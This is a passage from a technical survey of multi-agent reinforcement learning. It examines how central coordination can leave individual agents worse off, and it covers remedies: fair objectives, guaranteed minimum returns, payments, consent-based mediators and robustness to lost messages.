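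The lowest return measures only how badly off the worst-placed agent is. The geometric mean covers all agents, but it drops to zero if any agent's return is zero and has no useful meaning when returns are negative. Both measures can improve while an agent loses. For example, moving from returns of 4 and 3 to 10 and 2 raises the geometric mean from 3.5 to 4.5, even though the second agent is worse off.

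Agents that share one reward always have equal returns, so none of these measures is useful for comparing them. The people those agents serve may still fare very differently. *MAFE* (Lazri, Nakra and colleagues, 2025) simulates a healthcare system in which an insurer, a hospital and a central planner can all work towards the same objective while death rates differ between regions. It therefore measures fairness between groups of people instead of between agents.

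### Three ways coordination can hold an agent back

A global controller may assign an agent an action that benefits everyone else. In the river-cleaning game described earlier, cleaning makes apples grow but earns the cleaner nothing. If the agents are equally good at cleaning, the total reward doesn't depend on who does it, so the controller may give the job to the same agent every time. A designer can check for this by recording how often each agent takes the unrewarded action.

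Coordination can also stop an agent from making its own best reply. In the earlier version of the prisoner's dilemma where a controller makes agent 1 defect and agent 2 cooperate, agent 1 gets 7 and agent 2 gets 0. Agent 2 could earn 1 by defecting, which is also its outside payoff, so its whole loss comes from being unable to respond. With CTDE, no controller overrides agent 2 at run time, but training on the team reward can still give it a policy that cooperates. To measure the loss, the designer can freeze the other agents' policies, retrain agent 2 on its own reward and see how much its return rises.

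These two constraints often occur together, but not always. The only agent cleaning a river is making a sacrifice, but it has no better reply if stopping would make the apples disappear, because it would still earn nothing.

An agent can also lose because its reward is a small part of the training signal. Suppose agent A's rewards have a standard deviation of 10 and agent B's have a standard deviation of 1. If the two vary independently, B accounts for only about 1% of the variance in their sum. A network can then predict the sum well while ignoring what happens to B, and may miss actions that would help B without hurting A. One test is to give B's reward more weight in training. If B's return rises and the unweighted total doesn't fall, B's loss came from poor learning, not from a conflict between B's return and the total.

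An agent may also do badly for reasons other than coordination, such as a poor starting position or high costs. These lower its outside payoff as well as its coordinated return, so subtracting the outside payoff from the coordinated return largely removes their effect. It also matters whether an agent has interests of its own. The maintenance planner described earlier lets two costly components fail, but this harms nobody if one owner pays for the whole system.

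### A tower where the top floor eats first

Position alone can cause large differences between agents' rewards, even without a coordinator. *In Trust We Survive* (Chen, 2025) simulates a tower with one agent on each of four floors. A platform with four units of food moves down from the top, and each agent can take up to two units. Everyone survives if each agent takes one unit, but if the top two take two each, the bottom two get nothing. An agent's reward is the amount of food it eats, minus 1 if it starves to death. After every round, the agents move to random floors.

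The proportion of ordinary Q-learners that shared, taking no more than one unit, kept moving between about 30% and 70%. With Chen's method, in which agents build up trust based on how much food reaches them, the proportion stayed near 90%.

In another test, Chen forced all agents to eat greedily for the first 200 episodes. Afterwards, agents on the lower floors regained trust in the floor above more slowly, and their trust ended at a lower level. Chen attributes this to unequal access to food. However, the trust formula gives a higher value when more food is left on the platform, and even with perfect sharing, agents on the second floor see three units while those on the bottom floor see one. Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from the formula. The result also doesn't show how much food the lower floors lost, because trust is not a payoff.

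Comparing an agent's payoff with its outside payoff can show that the agent has a reason to object, but not that its objection is justified. In the tower, if the agents stayed on fixed floors and ate greedily without coordination, the top two would have outside payoffs of 2. A controller that gave everyone one unit would make those two worse off, although most people would consider the arrangement fairer.

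Moving agents between floors doesn't fully solve the problem either. Over many rounds of greedy eating, each agent still averages one unit per round, the same as with equal sharing. But hunger builds up, and an agent has a one-in-eight chance of spending any given three rounds on the bottom two floors. If it can't survive those rounds, the long-run average doesn't help it.

### Who loses in social dilemmas

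Kim and Sycara compared agents trained on the team's average return with agents trained on their own returns, using four random seeds. In their coin game, an agent earns 1 point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Of every 16 coins, 15 are green.

If both agents take every coin they can and each gets half, the red agent's reward averages 0.44 per coin and the green agent's averages −0.44. If each takes only coins of its own colour, green averages 0.94 and red 0.06. The total rises from 0 to 1, but red loses most of its reward. The environment produces few red coins, but without coordination the red agent does well because it can take green ones.

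In the experiment, the green agent earned more with team training, and the red agent earned more with individual training. The Gini coefficient differed little despite this reversal, at 0.474 with team training and 0.509 with individual training. The second figure is above 0.5, the maximum for two agents with non-negative returns, so an agent's return was negative in at least some runs.

In a river-cleaning game with four agents, team training led one agent to do most of the cleaning while another took most of the apples. The Gini coefficient was 0.558 under team training and 0.522 under individual training. The cleaner earned far less than its teammates, but it may have lost little from coordination. The individually trained agents failed to learn the task, so the cleaner would probably have earned very little without coordination too.

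The inequality in another study of this game seems to have a different cause. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) trained seven agents on the sum of their rewards. Only two learned to harvest apples, while the rest cleaned or did nothing. The group collected about 40 apples per episode, with a Gini coefficient near 0.8, close to the maximum of 0.86 for seven agents. With a fairer objective, the agents collected about 120 apples per episode and shared them roughly evenly.

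So the agents trained on the sum of rewards did badly even on that sum, and the inequality did not bring a higher total. Xu and colleagues in effect attribute this to poor credit assignment, because each agent's own reward was only a small part of its training signal. The runs lasted only 300,000 steps, and longer training might have narrowed the gap.

The results of both studies show how agents can lose when they train on a shared reward. Neither study used a global Q-network to choose joint actions, so the results don't show what effect adding one would have.

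### Evidence from rivers, traffic and ride-hailing

Studies of shared water provide some of the clearest results for individual agents. *Agent–based water resources management in complex decision–making contexts* (Giuliani, 2013) models a river and its tributary, which supply a city, a hydropower dam and two farming districts, and include two stretches that are important for fish. Without coordination, upstream users take what they want first. A central plan instead maximises the sum of the benefits to all six.

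The table shows the results for a medium flow of water, calculated from Giuliani's benefit formulas and water allocations:

| Interest | No coordination | Central plan | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 40.0 | 40.0 | 0 |
| Hydropower | 26.0 | 17.2 | −8.9 |
| Tributary farmers | 62.0 | 47.3 | −14.7 |
| Downstream farmers | 78.5 | 78.5 | 0 |
| Tributary fish habitat | −3.0 | 28.7 | +31.7 |
| Main river fish habitat | −23.0 | 29.4 | +52.4 |
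| *Total* | *180.5* | *241.0* | *+60.5* |

Here the central plan helps the worst-placed interests and reduces the benefits of users who could previously ignore them. The tributary farmers lose 24% because they take 12 units of water instead of 20. Without coordination, nobody acts for the fish, so much of the change may come from including the fish in the objective rather than from choosing all the actions jointly.

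Giuliani found a similar pattern in a model of the Zambezi River. Full cooperation reduced hydropower production upstream but improved both hydropower and water flows downstream. Just sharing information about upstream conditions and objectives also helped downstream interests, without making the upstream plants worse off.

Coordination can leave every agent better off. *Collaboration Could Be a Win-Win for Cascading Hydropower* (Petersen, 2026) models seven dams on the Columbia River. In the model, running the dams as one system raised each dam's annual revenue by 2.8% to 4.3%, compared with running them in four groups based on their owner or power marketer. Coordination let the dams use water that would otherwise have spilled past the turbines and generate more power when prices were high. It is probably easier for all the dams to gain than it would be for farms, because dams can pass the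 same water from one to the next, while farms use up the water they take.

These water studies used optimisation models, not learned Q-networks. Fu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Reservoir Management via Murmuration Intelligence* and found that decentralised reservoirs performed 8.8% better than centralised approaches. This figure covers the whole system, so it doesn't show whether any individual reservoir did worse.

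*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) measures the longest time that traffic at a junction goes unserved. A policy that penalised uneven queues greatly reduced this time compared with fixed signals. But fixed signals don't learn, so the comparison can't show how a central controller differs from independent learners.

Average earnings can hide differences between individual drivers in ride-hailing too. *Fair and Efficient Ridesharing* (2024) describes unequal incomes among drivers who work similar hours. *HCRide* (2025) treats each driver as an agent in a CTDE system and records each time an order sends a driver to an area the driver prefers to avoid. These records could show whether dispatch repeatedly gives the same drivers unwanted trips.

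None of these studies isolates the effect of a global Q-network on the worst-placed agent. The comparisons described earlier, which separate shared rewards from shared decisions, could do so if they reported every agent's return. The independent learners with their own rewards would provide the outside payoffs.

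## Limiting the losses of agents in weak positions

In the example with agents A and B, a coordinator that maximises the total picks plan X and leaves B with 1, although B would earn 3 without coordination. The designer can change what the coordinator maximises, guarantee B a minimum return, pay B out of A's gains, or let B refuse to take part. The table shows where each remedy leads:

| Arrangement | Agent A | Agent B | Total |
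|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Highest total (plan X) | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Fair objective (plan Y) | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Floor of 3 for B (X a third of the time, otherwise Y) | 7.33 | 3 | 10.33 |
| Plan X, with A paying B 4 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Coordinator that either agent can refuse | Up to 7.33 | At least 3 | Up to 10.33 |

### Fair objectives

A maximin objective ranks plans by their lowest return, which is 4 for Y and 1 for X, so Y ranks higher. A product objective multiplies the returns and also ranks Y higher, by 24 to 10. The α-fair objective switches from X to Y near α = 0.23. Choosing Y lowers the total by 1 point, or 9%, a loss known as the price of fairness.

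These objectives can also rank plans differently from each other. Suppose a third plan gave each agent 4.1 points. Maximin would rank it above Y, although A would lose 1.9 points and B would gain only 0.1. The product would still be higher for Y, at 24 compared with 16.8.

Another advantage of the product is that it doesn't depend on the units of each agent's reward. If the designer recorded B's rewards in units half as large, B's payoffs would double to 2 and 8, and the sum would favour Y instead of X. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) saw this effect in a simulated gathering task with three resources. When they raised the reward for one resource, an agent trained on a weighted sum switched to gathering it and neglected another. An agent trained on the product kept roughly the same balance.

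The product doesn't guarantee B its outside payoff because, like the geometric mean, it can rise while an agent loses. A designer can prevent this by multiplying the agents' gains over their outside payoffs, as in John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem. Y then scores 2 × 1 = 2, and X is excluded because B's gain is negative.

### Why fair objectives are harder to learn

Q-learning relies on the return being a sum of rewards, which lets it estimate future value without tracking what the agents have already earned. Suppose a controller gives one point to one of two agents at each of two steps. One agent gets nothing at each step, so the product of the rewards is always zero, and the sum of these products is zero whatever the controller does. But the product of the total returns is 1 if each agent gets a point and 0 if one agent gets both. The best second action therefore depends on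 who got the first point, which the state may not record.

Fan and colleagues proved that no efficient method can come arbitrarily close to the highest expected product in every task, unless P = NP. This holds even when the environment is fully known and has no randomness. Their proof uses tasks in which one indivisible item goes to one agent at each step, because dividing such items to maximise the product is already hard.

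The designer must also decide whether to judge average returns or each episode separately. If only averages count and the coordinator can switch between X and Y from one episode to the next, X alone maximises the α-fair objective up to about α = 0.12, a mixture does up to 0.71, and Y alone does above that. If each episode counts separately, the best plan changes directly from X to Y near α = 0.23. Fan and colleagues judge each episode separately, because a policy that gives everything to a different agent each time can produce equal average returns even though every episode is unfair.

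Their method, Welfare Q-Learning, stores a separate predicted return for each agent, $\mathbf{Q}(s,a)$, and keeps a running total, $\mathbf{R}$, of what each agent has received so far. After $t$ steps, it chooses the action

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} W\big(\mathbf{R} + \gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{Q}(s,a')\big)$$

where $W$ is the fair objective, such as the product. Agents that have received little so far therefore get priority. A global Q-network could use the same rule with one output per agent for every joint action.

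In both simulated tasks that Fan and colleagues tried, Welfare Q-Learning had a higher average product than weighted sums, mixtures of single-agent policies, and a version that ignored past rewards. It learned more slowly when it had to be fair to more agents. Fan and colleagues also state that the stored values always converge, but their argument assumes that a small change in the table causes only a small change in the update. This assumption fails at ties. For example, predicted returns of (10, 1) and (1, 10) have the same product, so a tiny change can switch the update from one to the other.

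### Gradient weights

Policy-gradient methods avoid part of this difficulty if average returns are what count. The chain rule splits the gradient of the fair objective into one ordinary gradient per agent:

$$\nabla_\theta W(J_1,\dots,J_N) = \sum_i \frac{\partial W}{\partial J_i}\,\nabla_\theta J_i$$

Here $J_i$ is agent $i$'s expected return. The only change to training is that the learner multiplies each agent's advantage by a weight, which it re-estimates as returns change. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses this general form. When the objective is the product of returns, *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) divides each agent's gradient by its average return.

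| Objective | Weight on agent $i$ | B's weight relative to A's under X | B's weight relative to A's under Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| α-fair, α = 0.5 | $1/\sqrt{J_i}$ | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Product (α = 1) | $1/J_i$ | 10 | 1.5 |
| α-fair, α = 2 | $1/J_i^2$ | 100 | 2.25 |
| Lowest return | 1 for the lowest, 0 for others | Only B counts | Only B counts |

With the product, a policy that follows X gains by moving towards Y, because A's loss of 4 counts as 0.4 and B's gain of 3 counts as 3. Once the policy follows Y, it stays there, because A's gain from moving back would count as 4/6 and B's loss as 3/4, which is larger.

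Using the fairness score as an ordinary reward doesn't work as well. In a simulated queue, *Reinforcement Learning for Joint Optimization of Multiple Rewards* (2019) gave a deep Q-network the current fairness score as its reward at each step, and the network did worse than a policy-gradient method throughout the episode.

### Tests of fair objectives

In *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) combine these weights with a method that updates agents one at a time and limits the size of each change. They prove that an idealised version never lowers the fair objective and approaches policies that no agent can improve alone. Such policies can still be far from the best joint policy, as in the Climb Game. The proof requires positive rewards and a fully visible state.

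The experiments used α values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in the river-cleaning game and in Harvest, where apples stop growing back if agents pick too many. In Harvest, agents trained with the fair methods collected slightly more apples than agents trained with the same methods on the sum, and shared them more equally. In the river game, the fair methods increased the number of apples only minimally, and an older fair version of MAPPO with no such guarantee seemed to do better than the new methods.

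Training became unstable when α was above 1 because agents with low returns received much more weight than the others. At α = 2, an agent with a return of 10 counts for only 1% as much as an agent with a return of 1. If the weakest agent gets stuck or explores badly, its noisy estimates then dominate every agent's update.

In their earlier experiment, Xu and colleagues raised the apple count from about 40 to about 120 by training agents on the product of their returns. They also varied how much weight each agent gave to the logarithms of the others' returns relative to its own. A weight of 0.7 produced the most apples, while full weight produced the fewest and the least equal shares. A fair team objective can therefore still have a credit-assignment problem, and giving more weight to each agent's own return reduces it.

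In Kim and Sycara's method, FCGrad, each agent estimates one gradient for its own return and another for the team's average, instead of optimising a fixed fair objective. If the two conflict, the agent follows the gradient of whichever return is lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other. In the river game, this gave an average return similar to that of team training and lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.558 to 0.223. Their proof covers an agent's effect on its own return and on the average, but an update that preserves both can still hurt a particular teammate.

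### How much fairness can cost

The price of fairness depends on how cheaply the task lets one agent's reward replace another's. In Kim and Sycara's coin game, where 15 of every 16 coins are green, the red agent can catch up only by taking green coins. Each one gives red 1 point and costs green 3, including the point green would have earned. The table shows the average results per coin if the agents collect every coin and red takes the stated share of the green ones:

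| Objective | Green coins taken by red | Green's return | Red's return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0% | 0.94 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Product | 13% | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Lowest return | 23% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

Full equality lowers the total return in this game by 44%. FCGrad reached nearly equal returns, with a Gini coefficient of 0.010, and had the highest minimum return of the methods that Kim and Sycara tested.

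Penalising inequality directly can make everyone worse off. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty to PPO based on how groups of agents differ in the rewards they have already received and in the rewards their value functions predict. The paper tests this penalty in a game where two teams grow berries of different colours. Half of the agents on each team can move only every second turn, which puts them at a disadvantage.

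The penalty reduced the reward gap between fast and slow agents by up to 50–60%. With the setting that gave the smallest gap, however, fast agents earned 56% less than under ordinary PPO, and slow agents 53% less. La Malfa and colleagues present this as a comparable sacrifice by both groups, but the remedy left the slow agents much worse off than without it.

The gap may have narrowed mostly because both groups earned less. Suppose fast agents originally earned 100 and slow agents 60. After these reductions, they would earn 44 and about 28, so the gap would fall by 60%, from 40 to 16. But slow agents would earn 64% as much as fast ones, only slightly more than the original 60%.

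The result also depends on the definition of fairness. One version of the penalty compares a game in which every agent is slow with one in which none is. Its fairest setting reduced the fast agents' rewards by 38% and the slow agents' by 42%. A milder setting raised the fast agents' rewards by 5% and the slow agents' by 18%, but left a larger gap between them. A designer using such a penalty should therefore check the disadvantaged agents' returns as well as the gap.

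### Guaranteeing a minimum return

A floor on each agent's return can limit B's loss without making the payoffs equal. The coordinator maximises the total subject to $u_i \ge d_i$ for each agent, where $u_i$ is the agent's return and $d_i$ its outside payoff. If it uses X with probability $q$ and Y otherwise, B's average is $4 - 3q$, so $q$ can be at most one third to meet B's floor of 3. At $q = 1/3$, the average total is 10.33, which is 6% less than under X.

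This protects B only on average, because B still earns 1 whenever the coordinator uses X. If B needs at least 3 in every episode, the coordinator must always use Y. If each agent's floor is the average payoff it would earn without the coordinator, the coordinator can always meet the floors by copying what the independent agents do.

The Lagrangian form turns the floor into a weighted objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \sum_i u_i + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(u_i - d_i)$$

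The multiplier $\lambda_i$ measures how much extra weight agent $i$ needs. After each round of training, the learner adjusts it with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_i - \eta\,(u_i - d_i)\big)$$

Each agent's multiplier rises while the agent is below its floor and falls while it is above. For fixed multipliers, the objective is again a sum of the agents' rewards, each multiplied by $1 + \lambda_i$. A global Q-network can therefore keep the ordinary Q-learning update, which makes floors easier to add than a product or maximin objective.

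For A and B, both plans score 11.33 when B's multiplier is 1/3, because B's reward then has a weight of 4/3. The controller chooses X below that multiplier and Y above it. No fixed multiplier makes it mix the plans in the right proportion. During training, the multiplier rises by $2\eta$ after each round of X and falls by $\eta$ after each round of Y, so the controller ends up using X about a third of the time. The final network alone would always follow one plan, so the designer has to save both policies and alternate between them.

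The multiplier also measures how much the total falls when the guarantee rises. Raising B's floor from 3 to 4 would lower the total by one third of a point, from 10.33 to 10.

### Paying the agents that lose

If agents can transfer payoffs, the coordinator can keep X and have A compensate B. A payment of 2 would restore B's outside payoff of 3, and A would still gain from coordination as long as it paid less than 6. A payment of 4 splits the gain equally, so each agent earns 2 more than without coordination. A then gets 6, the same as under Y, and B gets 5 instead of 4.

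Compensating an agent can preserve much more of the total payoff than changing the plan. In the coin game, the red agent's outside payoff is 0.44 per coin. Red would have to take 40% of the green coins to reach that payoff, which would reduce the total from 1 to 0.25. If green gave red 0.38 per coin instead, the total would stay at 1 and green would keep 0.56.

The agent or the person it serves must be able to use the payment. Money can compensate a company, but it can't replace the water that a fish habitat loses. Kim and Sycara raise a related objection to methods in which agents share part of their reward during training. In the river game, an apple picker can share its reward with a cleaner, but the cleaner still collects no apples. The integrated rewards described earlier also change what an agent learns without changing its payoff. To count as compensation, a transfer must continue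 after training and appear in the payoffs that the designer compares with $d_i$.

### Letting agents decline the coordinator

A coordinator can also let agents choose whether it acts for them. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) calls such a coordinator a mediator. Each agent either commits to the mediator, which then chooses the agent's action, or acts for itself. The agents learn from their own rewards, while the mediator learns to maximise the total return of the agents that have committed, called the coalition $C$.

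For agents to keep committing, the mediator must meet two conditions. The first, incentive compatibility, applies to members of the coalition, and the second, encouragement, applies to agents outside it:

$$\mathbb{E}[V_i(C)] \ge \mathbb{E}[V_i(C \setminus \{i\})] \quad \text{for } i \in C$$

$$\mathbb{E}[V_i(C \cup \{i\})] \ge \mathbb{E}[V_i(C)] \quad \text{for } i \notin C$$

$V_i(C)$ is agent $i$'s expected return when the coalition is $C$. A member's return must be at least what it would get by leaving, and an outsider's must be no higher than what it would get by joining. Ivanov and colleagues enforce both conditions with learned multipliers, as they do the floor.

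If B declines, A has nobody to coordinate with, so the agents return to 4 and 3. B would refuse a mediator that always chose X, and the total would fall to 7. B would accept a mediator that always chose Y, or one that mixed the two and chose X slightly less than a third of the time. With two agents, requiring consent therefore gives almost the same result as the floor.

Ivanov and colleagues tested a similar conflict in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. The agents earn 1 each if both defect and 2 each if both cooperate, but agent 2 can sacrifice itself, which gives agent 1 5 and agent 2 nothing. A mediator that only maximised the total learned to choose the sacrifice, so agent 2 refused to commit and both agents defected, for a total of 2. With the consent conditions, the mediator chose mutual cooperation 60% of the time and the sacrifice 40% of the time. Both agents committed in at least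 98% of cases, and the total was about 4.35, close to the 4.5 possible with consent.

The encouragement condition matters when there are more than two agents. In a three-agent version of the public goods game described earlier, an agent outside the coalition earns 1.33 if the mediator always contributes for the two members, more than the 1 it would earn by joining. To remove this advantage, the mediator should contribute only 75% of the time when the coalition has two members, which lowers the outsider's payoff to 1. In training, the mediator learned a rate of 77%.

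The difference grew with the number of agents. The table gives average rewards, where 1 is the best possible:

| Agents | No mediator | Mediator maximising the total | Mediator with consent conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

Longer commitments give the mediator more freedom because they allow a temporary loss that a later gain outweighs. In a two-step game, agent 1 lost 1 point from cooperation at the first step but gained 2 points at the second. When the agents could decide at every step, agent 1 committed to the first step 1% of the time. When they had to commit to both steps or neither, it committed 99% of the time.

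An agent that consents to join a coalition may still receive less than its outside payoff, which is what it would get if nobody had a coordinator. The agent compares joining with leaving while the others stay, so if the remaining coalition would treat an outsider badly, it may accept a low return because leaving would be even worse. The conditions also cover only one agent leaving at a time, so two members might still gain by leaving together. Ivanov and colleagues used small games with known solutions, and the results don't show how well a mediator would learn in a large environment.

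### Choosing who leads

A mediator can protect weak agents without choosing their actions. In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025), the mediator only picks the leader, the agent that moves first in each round. The leader chooses an action, and the others give a fixed response that is best for them in that round.

The games they use give the leader an advantage. In their version of Chicken, a leader that drives straight earns 7 and the follower 2, while a leader that brakes gives both 6. In their prisoner's dilemma, a leader that cooperates earns 2 and the follower 1, while a leader that defects earns 3 and the follower loses 2. Over four rounds with two agents, the lower of the two returns would be:

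| Behaviour | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| One selfish leader throughout | 8 | −8 |
| Selfish leaders that alternate | 18 | 2 |
| Fair leaders (alternating in the prisoner's dilemma) | 24 | 6 |

Rotating the leader helps, but getting leaders to act fairly helps more. The mediator does this by maximising the lowest return and keeping a record of what each agent has earned, so an agent that leads selfishly risks losing the role. This threat doesn't deter the leader in the last round, so the mediator can also move rewards between agents at the end of the game. It moves nothing if the last leader behaved well.

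Dodwadmath and Maghsudi ran each test five times. Their method reached the best possible minimum return in Chicken and came close in the prisoner's dilemma, with both two and four agents. Without the final transfers, leaders tended to become selfish in the last round. The method assumes that leading is an advantage and that agents can take turns at it. Agents also have no right to refuse the mediator, so the maximin objective protects them rather than consent.

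### Maximising the total or protecting each agent

The argument for maximising the total is that a larger total can make everyone better off. X with a payment of 4 from A to B is at least as good for both agents as Y, so a coordinator that chooses Y wastes a point. This argument depends on A making the payment. If A keeps all 10 points, B does not benefit from the larger total.

As earlier sections showed, maximising the total also makes sense when agents regularly swap positions or when one owner receives all the rewards. Protecting whichever agent is in position B then reduces the long-run return of the agents or owner that the protection is meant to help. The argument for maximising the total is much weaker when agents stay in one position or can't survive a run of bad rounds.

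Ivanov and colleagues argue that protecting agents from losses is part of cooperation. A selfish agent can easily exploit agents trained to put the total reward first, and a designer can set a self-driving car's reward but not what its passengers want. If the people behind the agents can withdraw, ignoring their interests also puts the total reward at risk, as the failed mediator in the sacrifice game shows. An owner who controls every agent doesn't face this risk.

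Xu and colleagues argue in their earlier paper that maximising the total could require a healthy person to donate a kidney to a stranger, because the stranger gains more than the donor loses. This moral objection applies to agents that represent people, but has little force for warehouse robots with no interests of their own.

Guaranteeing every agent its outside payoff can also be hard to justify. In the coin game, red earns 0.44 without coordination only because it takes green's coins, and green loses 2 points for each coin taken. Guaranteeing red 0.44 without transfers would reduce the total by three quarters to preserve what red gains by harming green. The designer can instead calculate outside payoffs with harmful actions ruled out. If neither agent may take the other's coins, red's outside payoff falls to 0.06, and the plan with the highest total already gives red that much.

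## Choosing how much coordination to keep after deployment

A team that coordinates well in a simulator may stop doing so once it is running, because messages get lost, goals change and machines break down. Some of these failures mostly hurt a central controller, while others mostly hurt agents that act alone:

| What changes | What usually suffers more | Sign in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Messages arrive late or not at all | Central execution, because every action depends on them | Return holds up as delivery worsens, then drops sharply |
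| The objective shifts | Separate execution, if the agents can't observe the shift | Return drops and stays low, although each agent still does its old job well |
| An agent fails or a new one replaces it | Separate execution if teammates can't tell, central execution if the controller accepts only the original team | Some jobs go undone while agents duplicate others |
| The controller fails | Central execution | Every agent's performance falls at the same moment |

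### Lost and late messages

In the box-pushing task with debris, what robot 2 does when its orders stop arriving matters more than the loss of the orders. When each side is clear half the time, a controller that reads both sensors averages 2.5 per attempt. If robot 2 waits when it receives no orders, robot 1 pushes alone a quarter of the time and the average falls to −0.5. If robot 2 instead pushes whenever its own side is clear, the average is 2.0, still better than the 1.5 that two robots deciding separately can earn.

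*AgentComm-Bench* (2026) tests teams under six communication problems: delay, lost packets, collapsing bandwidth, agents that update at different times, outdated memories and conflicting sensor readings. Resending a lost message often doesn't help. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (2026) points out that agents often have to act before a second copy could arrive.

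Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2022), in *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared agents that use only their own observations with agents trained on everyone's. Each agent still chose its own action, so the test covers shared information, not joint choice. In each episode, messages got through with a probability drawn at random between 0 and 1. The table gives average returns for QMIX over three training runs, where higher is better:

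| Task | Own observations only | Everyone's, with zeros for missing ones | Everyone's, with predictions for missing ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speaker guides a listener | −24.9 | −40.5 | −25.1 |
| One agent sees the target, the other sees positions | −62.2 | −67.4 | −28.8 |
| Two agents each see one axis | −177.8 | −201.2 | −145.7 |
| Four agents each see one axis | −1,132.6 | −1,146.4 | −850.0 |
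| Three agents see only themselves and the landmarks | −416.1 | −407.3 | −382.3 |
| Foraging | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

When zeros replaced missing observations, agents trained on everyone's observations did worse than separate agents in five of the six tasks. Across all four algorithms in the study, they did worse in 15 of 24 cases, sometimes only slightly. The zeros probably mislead the network, because it never had to handle missing data in training and a zero can also be a real position.

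Predicting the missing observations from earlier ones largely solved this. The method was best or tied for best in 22 of the 24 cases. In the foraging task, it beat separate agents only after Santos and colleagues also dropped messages during training, which raised its score from 0.44 to 0.60.

The average over random delivery rates doesn't show the rate at which performance breaks down. In *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss*, Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of predictor at fixed rates. In the task where one agent sees the target and the other sees positions, the return was −24.4 with every message delivered, −35.9 with 20% delivered and −102.6 with none. The return began to drop sharply when fewer than about 40% of messages were delivered. Their own version, which trains the predictor mostly on steps that went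 better than expected, raised the return without messages to −37.5.

In two other tasks, losing every message made almost no difference. A flat curve like this can mean that the agents cope well with the loss or that they weren't using the messages.

Robots can also keep following their last plan when messages don't arrive. In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026), this kept the decline in performance gradual as messages became rarer. When messages were missing 95% of the time, a single robot completed the task.

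Late messages need a different test, because they can be worse than none. If a robot moves one cell per step, a five-step-old report of its position can be wrong by five cells. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, score a late message by its gain minus its cost:

$$c = \big(Q_{\text{late message}} - Q_{\text{no message}}\big) - \lambda D$$

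$D$ measures how much the agent's action probabilities differ with a late message instead of a current one, and $\lambda$ weights that difference. Agents request messages only from teammates with a positive predicted score.

Gao and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the return lost to delay, based on the same kind of difference summed over time. The limit is very loose. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, a difference of only 0.02 at every step gives a limit of 20, which is the entire range of possible returns.

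In a StarCraft battle with delays of one to five steps, one paper's method won 87.5% of games under the easiest mix of delays and 63.3% under the hardest. Seven of the eight methods in its comparison won less often under the hardest mix. A designer can run a simpler version of this check by scoring a trained team with current messages, late messages and no messages.

### Changes to the team and failure of the controller

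*Coach-Player Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Team Composition* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses a small game to show why agents need to know who is on the team. The reward for a job is the highest skill among the agents that take it, minus 1 for each extra agent. If nobody takes the job, the reward is 1. With skills of 5 and 3, only the better agent should take the job. If that agent leaves the team and the other doesn't know, nobody takes the job and the reward is 1 instead of 3. When agents can talk only to their neighbours, news of a change travels one link per step, so it takes nine steps to cross a chain of ten agents.

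A controller that monitors the team could reassign a failed robot's job at once, but the controller may not work with the changed team. For example, a joint Q-network can ignore the failed robot's part of the joint action, but it has no outputs for an extra robot.

If the controller fails, how much the team loses depends on what the agents do next. If the box-pushing robots stop during an outage, central control earns less reward than separate control once it is down more than 40% of the time. When each side is clear nine times in ten, the threshold drops to 4.4%, because central control has little advantage even when it works. Robots that detect the outage and switch to their separate policies avoid this problem.

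### The case for a coordinator that stays on

Lee and colleagues argue in a position paper that teams trained with CTDE have no channel for realigning when conditions change, a weakness they call the recoverability gap. More training can help agents use their information better, but it can't give them information about a change that none of them can observe.

Their alternative, centralised training with mixed execution (CTME), keeps a coordinator that sends occasional instructions. One way to build it has two training stages:

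1. Each agent learns a range of distinct behaviours, such as skills or ways of reaching different goals, and learns to switch between them on a signal.
2. The designer freezes the agents and trains the coordinator on the team's reward. The agents' responses no longer change, so the coordinator has a stable environment to learn in.

Once the system runs, each cycle works as follows:

1. The coordinator reads the team's state, which may be a delayed or compressed summary, and sends each agent a goal or role.
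2. For the next $k$ steps, each agent chooses its own actions using its local history and the latest signal.
3. If a new signal doesn't arrive, the agent keeps the last valid one or falls back on its separate policy.

A coordinator that assigns roles can still have a very large number of combinations to choose from. Ten agents with four possible roles each have 1,048,576 combinations. Sending every agent the same signal, chosen from four, reduces the coordinator's options to four, but then it can't give agents different roles unless they interpret the signal differently.

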